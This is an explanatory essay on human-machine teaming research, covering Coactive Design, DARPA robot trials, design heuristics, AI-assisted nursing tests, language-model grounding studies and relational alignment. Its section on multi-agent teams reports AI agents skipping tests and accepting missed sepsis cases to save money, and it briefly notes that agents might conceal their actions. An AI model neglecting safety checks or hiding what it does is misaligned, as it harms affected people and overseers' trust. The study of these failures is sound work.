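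The comparison to a child washing dishes fits a coding agent's coordination better than its skill. The child is bad at both washing dishes and working with others, and can break only a few plates before an adult steps in. A coding agent may write database software faster than the engineer it works with and still misjudge what she knows or when to interrupt her. It could then copy thousands of batches wrongly before she noticed, so limits such as the ban on deleting the old table matter more for a skilled agent than for a clumsy one.

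## How are the requirements turned into a working design?

An engineer who accepts the ten challenges of 2004 still has to decide what to put on the screen and what to program into the machine. The requirement that an agent be directable, for example, doesn't specify which of its actions people need to change, or when. Matthew Johnson, a roboticist at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), tried to work out such details with a method he called Coactive Design. His co-authors included Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich, who had helped write the ten challenges.

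In the 2010 paper *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues argued that designers should work out how a machine and its partners will depend on one another before deciding what the machine should do alone. The order matters because a machine designed to work alone may be unable to accept help. For example, an operator can help a robot choose its route only if the robot's navigation program accepts outside guidance.

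Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues' *Coactive Design* (2014), a longer paper with the same main title, sets out the full method. The method starts from capacity, meaning everything a party needs to do an activity competently by itself. A robot that fetches drinks has to know where the refrigerator is, be able to open it and have enough battery to get back. If it lacks any of these, it is dependent. Interdependence is the set of relationships that the parties use to manage such dependencies. Some dependencies are hard, as when a robot has no means of opening a door. Others are soft, meaning the robot could manage alone but a partner's help would make the work faster or more reliable. A colleague who mentions that it has started to rain is meeting a soft dependency. Johnson and colleagues suspected from their own observations that great teams differ from good ones mainly in how they handle soft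 dependencies.

Meeting one dependency often creates another. A guide dog gives a blind person a way to navigate, but the person then needs a way to control where the dog goes. A designer who adds a helpful function to a machine therefore has to recheck the rest of the design.

### The trouble with levels of autonomy

Many designers used a scale of automation levels to make the same decisions. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated underwater robots, described ten such levels. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before acting, and at level 10 it ignores the person. Later researchers treated choosing a level, or rules for moving between levels, as the main design problem.

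Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, objected that a single scale of autonomy mixes up two meanings of the word. One is self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, as when a robot vacuum cleaner cleans a room. The other is self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, which the Mars rover largely lacked because engineers controlled it tightly. A machine near the middle of the scale may be able to do every part of a task but do nothing until a person asks. It is then fully self-sufficient but not at all self-directed, so the label "semi-autonomous" is of little use to a designer.

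The order of the levels is also doubtful. A computer that lists options may have more influence over the outcome than one that selects an option, even though it appears to have less power, if it filters the list and the person has no other way to find out what the options are. A machine's rating also changes with the size of the task. Some of the driverless cars in a US government race could follow a road but not deal with traffic, so they were semi-autonomous on the race course but would have been fully autonomous on an empty road.

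The practical objection to levels of automation is that they don't show designers how a change will affect the people involved. Suppose a computer lists options and waits for the operator to ask it to choose one. If the designer removes the request, the computer moves up the scale, but the operator can no longer keep it from choosing and may no longer see the alternatives. Johnson and colleagues wanted an analysis that would reveal those losses in advance.

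Their criticism applies mainly to how later researchers used the scale. Sheridan and Verplank's original table covered only "a single elemental decisive step", and it had separate columns for the person's functions and the computer's, with arrows between them. Sheridan later said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken the levels. A short scale may still be good enough to describe a product roughly, but it is a poor guide to building one.

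### From a task to a set of requirements

Coactive Design replaces the scale with a table, which Johnson and colleagues call an interdependence analysis. They illustrate it with a robot that Terrence Fong built for his doctoral research in 2001. The robot could drive around obstacles but sometimes misjudged whether it could drive over one. The analysis proceeds in five steps:

1. **Break the task down.** Driving to a destination includes detecting an obstacle, judging whether it is passable, and going over or around it.
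2. **List the capacities each part needs.** These include knowledge, perception, decisions and physical abilities. Judging an obstacle requires a view of it and the ability to interpret that view.
3. **List the possible arrangements.** The robot might perform a step with the operator in support, or the operator might perform it with the robot in support. Each arrangement has its own columns.
4. **Rate every party by colour.** For the party performing the step, green means able to do it, yellow not fully reliable, orange some capacity but not enough, and red none. For a supporting party, red means unable to help, orange able to supply something the performer must have, yellow able to make the result more reliable, and green able to make the work more efficient.
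5. **Choose which relationships to support, and work out what each requires.** Fong's robot rates yellow on judging obstacles, and the operator can make its judgement more reliable, so this is a soft dependency worth supporting.

The requirements come under three headings. The operator has to see the obstacle (observability). The robot has to ask for help before it proceeds, so that the operator can count on being asked (predictability). The operator's answer has to change what the robot does (directability). Fong met all three requirements with a handheld computer that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself.

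These headings cover most of the ten challenges. Observability includes revealing one's status, interpreting signals and managing attention. Predictability includes the Basic Compact and models of one's partners, while directability includes negotiating goals. All three apply in both directions, so a robot may also need to observe and direct the operator, for example by warning of a hazard. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that they do not directly address the tenth challenge, controlling the cost of coordination. But they advise designers to provide just enough observability, predictability and directability for the chosen relationships, since too much information can be as harmful as too little.

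### Picking up a hose

IHMC used the method in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest that the US military's research agency set up to encourage the development of robots for disaster work. The first round, in 2013, was simulated. Each team remotely operated the same virtual humanoid robot, Atlas, through three tasks: crossing rough ground, driving a car, and attaching a hose to a spigot and turning on a valve. The organisers delayed communication by at least half a second and rewarded teams that sent less data, partly to encourage autonomous robots. IHMC sent more data to keep the operator involved and accepted some penalty for doing so.

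Picking up the hose was one part of the third task. The analysis of four of its steps came out roughly as follows:

| Step | Robot | Operator | What the design needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the hose | Cannot | Can do it easily from video | A way for the operator to show the robot where the hose is |
| Walk without falling | Can, if the walking software is good | Can add little, because of the delay | Very reliable walking software |
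| Position the hand | Not fully reliable | Not fully reliable | A preview of the movement, and ways for either to correct or replace the other's attempt |
| Check the grasp | Cannot | Can, with a suitable view | A pause for the check, a view around the hand, and the option to try again |

The team used the table to decide how to spend their nine months of preparation. They put great effort into walking, because nobody could help the robot balance. They put none into software for recognising hoses, because they expected it to be less reliable than a person. Where neither the robot nor the person was fully reliable, they supported both.

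For the hose, the team gave the operator a virtual copy to drag into place on a three-dimensional model of the scene. The robot then used the copy's position to plan its footsteps and movements. Because the model relied on the robot's estimate of its location, an error in that estimate made the virtual hose drift away from the real one on the screen. The operator could see the drift and drag the virtual hose back, and did so 34 times in the contest's five hose runs. For the hand, a virtual arm showed where a command would put the real arm, and turned red if the real arm could not reach that position.

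The operator used the virtual arm for 99 per cent of arm commands and controlled individual joints for the remaining 1 per cent. Joint control was worth supporting despite its rare use, because three of the five runs required it. Johnson and colleagues report that they would have failed those runs without it.

To automate the grasp, the team recorded a successful sequence of actions as a script and had the robot replay it. This failed repeatedly because, as the table shows, the robot couldn't check its own grasp, and the script gave the operator no chance to do so. The team then made the script run one step at a time, with a preview of each step. The operator could now see a failure coming but could only abort and write a new script. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

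In the contest, the team used about ten scripts in each hose run, and only half of them ran without intervention. Eight of the fifty scripts failed even with the operator's help, but the team recovered every time. The interventions allowed the joint system to finish the task, though an engineer trying to maximise autonomy might regard so many as a defect. The requirements of observability and predictability came first, but they weren't enough to make the script work until the operator could also redirect it.

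### What the contest results can show

IHMC won the virtual round, for which 26 teams had qualified, with 52 of a possible 60 points. Worcester Polytechnic Institute came second with 39. The next round, in December 2013, used physical robots. According to WUWF, a public radio station in Florida, IHMC placed second overall and first among the seven teams using Atlas, while the other top-scoring teams had built their own robots. IHMC was second again in the 2015 finals, according to *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* (Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues, 2017).

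This is a strong record for a method that grew out of a theory of conversation. The virtual round is the best evidence because every team had the same simulated robot, so better hardware cannot explain the result. IHMC's robot fell 12 times, as often as the runner-up's, so avoiding falls doesn't explain its win either.

But the contest results cannot separate the effect of the method from the skill of the people who used it. IHMC's programmers may have been better, and its walking software would have helped under any design method. Isolating the method's effect would have required comparable teams to prepare for the same tasks with and without it, and no one ran that comparison. The figures on how often the operator used each feature show that the features were useful to someone trained on them, but they don't show that another design would have done worse. Johnson and colleagues concede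 that a creative designer could have invented the same features without Coactive Design, but they claim that it provides a repeatable procedure and a way to judge the results.

Carnegie Mellon, which placed third in the finals, used a method like IHMC's, according to its team leader, Tony Stentz, quoted in The Robot Report. Stentz described the robot and the human as each doing what it is good at, which is close to the language of the Fitts lists that Coactive Design was supposed to replace. A team can evidently build a good partnership between human and robot without adopting Coactive Design, or at least without using its vocabulary.

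### From a method to checklists

Coactive Design takes a lot of work because its users have to analyse a task closely and repeat the analysis as the design changes. Other researchers condensed the same literature into lists that a designer could apply more directly.

McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, wrote one for MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government. It sorts requirements into ten themes. Five are familiar from the ten challenges: observability, predictability, directability, directing attention and common ground. The others are:

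- **Exploring the solution space:** the machine produces several distinct courses of action and helps people compare their consequences.
- **Adaptability:** people and machine have more than one way to respond when something unexpected happens.
- **Calibrated trust:** people can tell when to rely on the machine and when to watch it more closely.
- **Information presentation:** displays are simple enough to understand.
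- **Design process:** designers study the work and involve its users.

A development team is meant to tailor these general requirements to its own system by interviewing people who do the job. McDermott and colleagues recommend at least three to five interviews of about 90 minutes for each role. For a pilot, a co-pilot and a mission manager, the minimum is nine interviews, or about thirteen and a half hours, which would add little to the cost of most military systems. The guide is written for specialists in human factors or cognitive engineering, so a team without one may struggle to use it.

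Morey, Walli and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Joint Activity Design Heuristics*, compiled a shorter list of ten requirements for machines, which they called partial and preliminary. Three members of the group later developed it into fourteen heuristics, or rules of thumb for evaluating a design. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, drew on a review of 120 articles and organised the heuristics by what a team has to do:

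| Team function | Heuristics |
|---|---|
| Detecting events | Signals people can tell apart; data arranged so that patterns stand out |
| Making sense of them | Displays that match the complexity of the situation; data shown in context |
| Adapting | As little assertiveness as will do; deference to people; adjustable human involvement |
| Shifting perspective | Overview and detail together; easy movement between views |
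| Coordinating | Explanations of how the machine works in general; explanations of its current decision; clear modes; predictable behaviour; visible misalignment |

Much of this restates older advice in a form an evaluator can score from 1 ("clearly violated") to 5 ("clearly applied"). For instance, the A320's vanishing altitude limits would score badly on predictable behaviour. Three of the heuristics go noticeably beyond the older advice.

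The heuristic on assertiveness ranks how forcefully a machine intervenes, from displaying information neutrally, through highlighting and recommending, to interrupting people, blocking their work and finally taking over. Designers should go no higher than they need to, because a forceful intervention does more damage when it is wrong. Jalaeian and colleagues count any technology that filters information or draws an inference, including all AI, as at least moderately assertive. This is another scale of levels, but it ranks the effect on the person rather than the machine's independence, and designers can apply it to each function separately.

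People can adjust their involvement only if their workload allows it. An override button is of little use to someone too busy to notice that it is needed. If people have so many other duties that they must rely on the automation, they will be held responsible for actions they had no real chance to control. Woods described much the same problem in 1985, and under the heuristic, designers check for it before a system goes into service.

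The most demanding heuristic concerns misalignment, by which Jalaeian and colleagues mean a mismatch between the automation's model and the actual world. A display must reveal such a mismatch even when the automation has not detected it. Since the automation can't report an error it has no sign of, their solution is to show its output beside other evidence. For example, if mud on a sensor makes a driverless vehicle register obstacles on a clear road, no warning light will come on, because the vehicle hasn't detected a fault. But a person who can compare the supposed obstacles with an ordinary view of the road can spot the error at once. This works only if the same fault hasn't affected the other evidence and the person has time to look.

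The lists have also become less mutual over time. The Basic Compact put obligations on every party, and Coactive Design had robots directing people as well as people directing robots. MITRE's theme of directability covers only people directing machines, and the 2025 list requires machines to defer. Both give the same reason, that people remain accountable for the outcome. This rule is sensible for a product in use, but it mostly abandons the idea that partners negotiate.

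### Why forty years of advice changed so little

McDermott and colleagues observed that designers of operational systems rarely used the guidance that preceded these lists. Morey and colleagues wrote that forty years of rich advice had not had a large-scale impact, and blamed this partly on a failure to translate the advice into language and tools that designers and other decision-makers could use.

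"Maintain common ground" is hard to program, and the IHMC table shows how much more useful a requirement becomes when it refers to a particular hand and hose. Jalaeian and colleagues also recognized this problem and tested their wording with practitioners. Eight tried a preliminary version on five designs. After revisions, thirteen others each used the new version to evaluate two technologies and commented on the language.

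Translation is probably only part of the explanation. It is a convenient one for researchers because it implies that their advice was right and only presented poorly. MITRE put the guidance into engineering requirements in 2018, yet five years later Morey and colleagues were still describing much the same gap. Five years is short in military procurement, so this doesn't refute them, but it is a reason to look for other causes.

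Incentives probably affect whether a design meets the requirements. IHMC's engineers were competing for a score that depended on the robot and operator together, so a bad partnership would lower their own score. A company that sells automation often doesn't bear the consequences of a bad partnership so directly. Its customers may be buying the product to cut staffing costs, and operators who work around its faults make them hard to see. A clearer checklist of requirements won't change these incentives.

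Buyers also have little evidence of how much they would gain. The practitioners' feedback helped clarify the fourteen heuristics, but it did not measure whether designs that score well on them lead to better work. Jalaeian and colleagues themselves call for research on that question.

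## Do people and machines perform better together when the requirements are met?

Dane Morey and Michael Rayo, who worked on the design heuristics, also ran a large experiment with David Woods on how AI advice affects nurses' judgement, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. They measured how well people assessed patients with an AI system's help, both when its advice was good and when it was poor. Evaluators often measure only how accurate a system is by itself.

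The participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each worked through ten historical cases from intensive care and rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. Good performance meant high concern for emergency patients and low concern for the others. Participants always saw a chart of the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and background. For some cases they had only the chart, and for others they also had one of three AI aids:

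- a prediction, given as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention;
- annotations that highlighted relevant data on the chart;
- the prediction and the annotations together.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants performed 53 to 67 per cent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. A loss can exceed 100 per cent because the researchers divided the change in participants' concern by the gap between their ratings of emergency and non-emergency patients without AI. For example, if unaided participants rated emergency patients 7 and the others 4, a gain of 60 per cent would raise an emergency patient's rating by 1.8 points, to 8.8. A loss of 100 per cent would lower it by 3 points, to 4, the same rating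 as a non-emergency patient.

The loss is surprising because the nurses and the algorithm seemed to complement each other. Nurses working alone easily handled some cases that the algorithm struggled with, but when they saw a misleading prediction, they consistently misjudged those cases instead of overruling it. Follow-up analyses suggested that participants could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong. The researchers do not attribute the misjudgments to laziness or to a decision to let the machine do the work.

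Adding explanatory annotations to a prediction made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". Annotations without a prediction had similar but weaker effects, both good and bad.

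These results bear on two of the fourteen heuristics. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend showing a machine's output beside other evidence so that people can spot a mismatch. The nurses had such evidence and still followed the prediction, so displaying it is not enough to make a machine's errors observable. The weaker effect of annotations fits the advice to use the least assertive aid that is adequate. But annotations also helped less when they were right, so a hospital would need to know how often the algorithm misleads before choosing between annotations and predictions.

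Most participants were students, and they read old records instead of caring for patients they could examine and recheck later. Experienced nurses might be better at resisting a bad prediction, but 12 nurses are too few to tell. The AI Frontiers article cites other studies in which years of experience did not reliably predict who would recover from an AI system's mistakes.

### Why an average can mislead

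The nursing experiment is an example of Joint Activity Testing, a method that Rayo's laboratory has developed since 2020. Morey and Rayo's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* describes it as evaluating how people and machines perform together as the challenge increases. Testers choose cases that range from easy to hard, including some in which the machine performs badly, and plot joint performance against difficulty. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, a page that promotes the method to industry, uses "brittleness" to mean a collapse in performance under difficult conditions. A brittle system's performance drops suddenly as difficulty increases, while a more robust system's declines gradually.

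An average score can hide such a drop. Suppose that good predictions improve nurses' performance by 60 per cent, misleading ones worsen it by 110 per cent, and 5 per cent of predictions are misleading. The average change is 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 110 = 51.5 per cent, which looks like a large improvement. Yet among 10,000 patients, 500 would get a worse assessment than without AI. With the same two effects, the average would stay positive until about 35 per cent of predictions were misleading. The average also gives unnecessary concern the same weight as missing concern, although missing concern is more likely to lead to a patient's death.

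Sorkin and Woods showed in 1985 that the best setting for an alarm depends on the person judging the alarm. Joint Activity Testing applies the same reasoning to whole systems, whose joint performance is usually too complicated to calculate from a model. Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) gives two minimum requirements that the researchers draw from the nursing study. Evaluators should test people and AI together, and they should include cases where the AI performs well, moderately and badly.

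Such tests cost more and take longer than running an algorithm on stored data, and they require expertise that many organisations lack. The developers also hope to extrapolate from the results to untested situations. This seems reasonable for somewhat harder versions of the same cases, but less convincing for a new kind of failure. The developers accept that no test before deployment can cover everything that happens in practice.

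### Testing the requirements themselves

The nursing experiment shows that people can do worse with a machine than without it, but not whether a machine that met the requirements would have prevented this. The researchers varied the quality and presentation of the advice, but they did not test, for example, whether nurses would have done better if they could question the algorithm.

*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that people and AI together performed worse, on average, than whichever was better alone. This is a reason not to assume that two parties are better than one. But the average covers both systems that people could work with easily and systems that they could not, so it is weak evidence about the requirements. Much research on people and AI has the same limitation.

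Two other studies that Choudhuri and colleagues cite come closer. In one, transparency made people accept AI advice more often, whether or not it was correct. In the other, people relied less on bad advice when they had to think about the problem before seeing the answer, but they also liked the tool less. The first result, like the nurses' response to annotations, suggests that observability requires more than transparency, because information about a machine's reasoning can persuade people without helping them judge it.

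A direct test would change one property that the requirements cover, keep the rest of the machine the same, and measure joint performance. Two recent lines of research do something like this, one on common ground between people and language models and the other on how teams of AI agents divide responsibility.

### Common ground with a language model

Psychologists often study common ground with a matching game. One player, the director, describes an ambiguous picture, and the other, the matcher, has to pick it out of a set. Two people playing repeatedly usually settle on a short name for each picture, such as "the ice skater", and need fewer words each time.

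Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5 could do this with a human partner. Their 109 participants were students, who played 50 turns with either a person or the model and weren't told which. The pictures were ten figures made from simple geometric shapes. Partners took turns as director and learned after each turn whether the matcher had chosen correctly. The researchers also had the model play against copies of itself:

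| | Two people | Person and GPT-5 | Two copies of GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices, first ten turns | 81% | 54% | 56% |
| Correct choices, last ten turns | 93% | about 70% | 99% |
| Words per description, last ten turns | 6 | about 30 | 56 |

GPT-5 could evidently form conventions, since two copies of it reached almost perfect accuracy together. Their descriptions were long and relied mostly on geometry, while people preferred comparisons with familiar things. GPT-5 also failed to learn from its human partners' responses, which in Clark's terms were evidence of understanding. Other directors kept more of a description's wording if it had worked the last time, but GPT-5 did not measurably do this with a human matcher.

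In a second experiment with 142 participants, Jones and colleagues instructed one version of the model to use comparisons, keep descriptions short and shorten them further as the game went on. Its descriptions became as short as those of human pairs, and it began to reuse the ones that had worked, but accuracy improved only slightly and remained far below that of two people. Jones and colleagues suggest that people and models also interpret the pictures differently, which an instruction about style would not change.

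Players in that game could not ask each other questions, which is how people normally repair misunderstandings. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) let players chat freely. A director described 12 baskets, in order, to a matcher who had to find them among 16. Each pair did this four times with the same baskets. The researchers used GPT-5.2 and collected games from 89 pairs.

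Accuracy rose by an average of 4.0 percentage points a round when both players were human. When a person directed the model, accuracy showed no clear change. When the model directed a person, accuracy fell by 15.3 points a round, or about 46 points between the first round and the last. Human directors and the model shortened their descriptions at almost the same rate, but the model reused fewer and fewer of its words from the previous round, while human pairs' reuse stayed level. A short description works only if the listener remembers what it refers to, so the changes in wording probably made the model's shortened descriptions hard for the human matchers to interpret.

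Only 17 pairs had the model as director, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Zeng and colleagues also told the model to be concise and switched off its extended reasoning so that it would respond quickly. Newer models, or the same model with more time, may do better. Pairs of models improved in the first experiment but got worse in the second. But in both experiments, people and models had trouble building on their earlier exchanges in a task that human pairs learn quickly.

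Models also start fewer of the exchanges that build common ground than people do. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Shaikh and colleagues in which language models asked for clarification and acknowledged their partners less than people did, and seemed to presume that common ground already existed. Presuming this is the error that lets a Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown begin. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) counts clarification requests in a puzzle task, such as "which red piece?", and the repairs that follow. According to Lindley and colleagues, models can clear up an ambiguous word and still fail to detect that they and their partners understand the task differently.

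### Liking a partner and working well with one

Researchers could save time by asking people how well a machine cooperates, if people's answers were a good guide. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents two questionnaires for this purpose. In the Perceived Cooperativity Scale, users rate statements such as "I had the feeling that the agent could communicate its status to me" from 1 to 6. The statements are based on eight characteristics of a good agent that Bradshaw, Feltovich and Johnson listed, including observability, reliability and directability. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements about the sense of being a team, the user's own contribution and the partner's.

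The researchers tried the questionnaires on 409 people in three studies. In one, 94 students played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and depend on hints from their partners. Each student played with a person, with a program whose rules came from human play, and with a program that had learned by playing with the first program. Human partners scored an average of 4.1 for cooperativity, the rule-based program 3.7 and the learning program 2.4. The researchers had predicted this order. In the other studies, 182 people used chatbots to check facts, and 133 drivers rated Tesla's trip planner. Answers to the cooperativity statements were highly consistent with one another in all three studies.

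The scale can thus separate partners that people find cooperative from those they don't. Players learned what kind of partner they had before they filled in the questionnaire, so attitudes to machines may explain part of the difference between people and programs. Those attitudes wouldn't explain the much larger gap between the two programs. Players also rated their own contribution almost identically whichever partner they had, so these ratings may reflect how people see themselves more than how well the team worked.

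The researchers removed one statement, about whether the partner could realise that the two had different approaches to the goal, because people answered it inconsistently and with little confidence. This was reasonable for a questionnaire, but detecting such differences is an important part of maintaining common ground. Users may be unable to tell whether a partner can do it.

Attig and colleagues say they have not yet linked the scores to task performance or error rates. The matching game gives reason to expect a weak link. People rated the model with the humanlike instructions higher on every question, and 59 per cent took it for a person, but people and the model still misunderstood each other far more often than human pairs did.

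Clarifying questions, which would help models build common ground, raise a similar worry. *Is That Clear?* (2026) suggests that users who answer them may feel understood and then check the model's next answer less carefully, even if it contains errors. This is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, a machine could meet the common ground requirement better and still make the joint system worse at catching mistakes.

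### Teams made only of AI agents

Companies increasingly give a large task to several AI agents instead of one, so agents have to coordinate with each other as well as with people. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model, using five models from Anthropic, which employs two of the researchers. In the software tasks, each team's manager divided the work among eight programmers, who could not message one another.

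One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the program had to treat at least 27 of them. At $4,000 for each treated patient and $500 for each of the other 73, the average would be at least $1,445. Every team therefore had to decide how many patients' lives to risk for the budget.

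Teams generally chose to save more money and miss more cases than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, teams caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower, or 16 to 17 fewer of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender that limits misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four had gaps of 12 to 17. A supervisor therefore cannot predict how a model will behave in one kind of team from how it behaves alone or in another kind of team.

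Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, less likely to discover that it harmed patients, and less likely to fix the harm when they did discover it. Across the models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team. The difference shrank to 4 points when the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. This is a statistical association, and another language model coded the agents' records. The same behaviours explained less of the gap in the news task.

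Each programmer had usually done its own part correctly. On the Miami flight, too, the controllers and the dispatcher had each attended to their own job, and the danger came from how their work interacted.

The researchers then tried several ways of organising the team:

- **Group chat:** all nine agents could raise questions and problems. This helped somewhat with two models in the sepsis task but was unreliable overall.
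- **Review:** agents checked one another's work, in some versions with instructions to look for safety problems. This did not reliably help.
- **Shared responsibility:** every programmer was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program. This did not reliably help either.
- **A safety lead:** one programmer had to make sure that the whole program was safe, and could change any file. This helped in most cases.
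- **A safety lead and a safety document:** the manager also wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work. This was the most reliable arrangement, although it closed only part of the gap for one model in the news task.

Some of these changes also added safety instructions, which might have improved the results on their own. The researchers therefore compared the teams with single agents that had received similar reminders and with single agents that had not.

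These results come closest to a controlled test of coordination in this group of studies, though no people took part. They qualify the requirements' emphasis on communication. Agents could signal to one another through the chat and see one another's work through review, but still treat a dangerous result as somebody else's problem. The safety lead had a duty to look at the whole and the power to change it. The Basic Compact covers part of this, since it requires partners to help with the joint goal, but it doesn't settle who must act when a problem falls outside everyone's assigned task.

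The team's choice is "less safe" only compared with the single agent's, which Srinivasan and colleagues treat as the standard. That standard is easy to accept in the sepsis task, because the cheaper choice lets patients die. In other tasks, a team that balances two goals differently from the single agent might not be wrong.

### Where the ten challenges stand

The experiments here cover only some of the ten challenges, so the following comparison with what Klein and colleagues expected in 2004 is partly a matter of judgement:

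| Challenge | Current systems |
|---|---|
| 1. Basic Compact | Partly met: agents can accept a task and report trouble, but may ignore harm outside their own part |
| 2. Model partners | Better than expected for people in general, weak for a particular partner |
| 3. Be predictable | Not met: behaviour changes with the task and the team |
| 4. Be directable | Better than expected: ordinary language is enough to change what an agent does |
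| 5. Reveal status and intentions | Better than expected at giving explanations, but people can still miss errors |
| 6. Interpret signals | Better than expected with explicit messages, weak with subtle ones |
| 7. Negotiate goals | Possible in conversation, but these experiments do not test it with people |
| 8. Plan collaboratively | Better than expected at dividing work, less reliable as circumstances change |
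| 9. Manage attention | Unsettled: a strong signal can draw attention to the wrong thing |
| 10. Control coordination costs | Not reliably met |

Progress is clearest in the challenges that depend on language. Klein and colleagues expected agents to struggle with anything other than a formal command, but today's models can follow instructions that no designer anticipated. The humanlike version of GPT-5 changed the length and style of its descriptions as soon as the researchers instructed it to. The instruction did much less to help it understand its partners, which is what they wanted.

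Predictability has probably improved least. Klein and colleagues warned that more capable agents would be harder to predict, and the differences between tasks in Srinivasan and colleagues' results fit that warning. Accurate explanations may help people anticipate what a machine will do, but a machine might conceal what it is doing.

Lindley and colleagues studied two research teams and their own use of files shared by people and agents. They argue that in long projects, a plan can remain in the files after the reasons for it have changed, and that an agent may keep following it because nothing marks it as out of date. They cite a study by Gloaguen and colleagues in which files of background information for agents raised costs and did not generally improve results. Lindley and colleagues have not yet tested their proposals. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examines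 whether common ground survives when an agent compresses past conversations into memory and uses them later. For example, an agent might remember that a customer prefers morning deliveries but forget that it and the customer agreed to an exception for this week.

The effort of coordination is hard to judge because it may fall on someone other than the user. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a survey in which 38 per cent of American desk workers said they had received "workslop", poor AI-generated work that colleagues had passed to them. They estimated that dealing with it took 3.4 hours a month. The person who used the AI may have saved time and would probably have rated it a helpful partner.

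## Which ideas of relational alignment did the requirements anticipate?

A machine can be a helpful partner to its user and still make life worse for others, such as the colleagues who receive workslop. AI researchers study this wider problem as alignment, the fit between what an AI system does and what the people it should serve intend or value. Many have treated alignment as the developer's job of finding out what people want, building a system that pursues it, and testing whether it does. Since 2024, several groups have argued that alignment also depends on the continuing relation between people and the system. They call alignment "bidirectional" when people and the system both adapt. Klein and colleagues had asked for much of this twenty years earlier, using different terms and for different reasons.

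### Adapting in both directions

Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) began with 34,213 papers, mostly from computing conferences between 2019 and January 2024, and analysed 411 in detail for *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They concluded that researchers often treat alignment as static and one-way. Their definition covers both directions. "Aligning AI to humans" means using what people specify to train, steer and customise a system, and "aligning humans to AI" means helping people understand, criticise, work with and adapt to it.

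The second phrase includes training, but it also covers teaching people to find a system's errors and to decide when not to use it. The wording is unfortunate because it sounds like the old remedy of training the operator to suit the equipment.

Shen and colleagues give two main reasons for studying both directions. The first is that some faults appear only in use. In one study they cite, explanations that developers had thought effective did not help people spot an AI system's mistakes. The second is that using AI changes people. Another study found that AI assistance altered how writers saw their work and how they did it, which created new requirements for the next assistants.

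Shen and colleagues also ask what a system should align with, and compare six answers drawn largely from the philosopher Iason Gabriel. Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to book the cheapest flight to her sister's wedding. If it follows her instruction, it may book one that lands after the ceremony. If it follows her intention, it will book the cheapest one that arrives in time. It could also follow the preference shown by her past behaviour, perhaps for overnight flights, even though she always regrets them. Or it could go by what she would want if she were rational and informed, or by what is objectively good for her. Shen and colleagues choose the sixth answer, human values, meaning that AI should do what people morally ought to do, as individuals or society define it.

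Later papers put more weight on the relationship between the person and the AI system. *Rationalize* (2026), which applies the idea to data analysis, repeats three challenges from this literature: alignment is an ongoing process, human values are hard to model, and design must support "mutual adaptation rather than simple control". *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) compares methods by the ethical unit each uses. In training on human feedback, the unit is a pair of answers, one of which people prefer. In Constitutional AI, which trains a system on written rules, it is the principle. In the paper's own framework, it is the relationship. The paper argues that a person cannot serve as a fixed standard because the person and the AI system shape each other over time.

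### Five pairs of ideas

The older requirements and the relational papers overlap most in these places:

| Older requirement | Relational idea | What matches | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual predictability | Mutual understanding | Each side needs a model of the other | Predicting an action is different from judging it |
| Directability | Continuing human correction | People can change what the machine does during use | Correction may also change the system for later users |
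| Common ground | Repair of misread intent | Partners have to share a context | The older theory explains better how misunderstandings go unnoticed |
| Goal negotiation | Revision of aims during use | Nobody can settle every aim in advance | Using the system may itself change what a person wants |
| Basic Compact | Reciprocal commitment | Both sides have a part to play | The Compact is about duties, bidirectional alignment mainly about adaptation |

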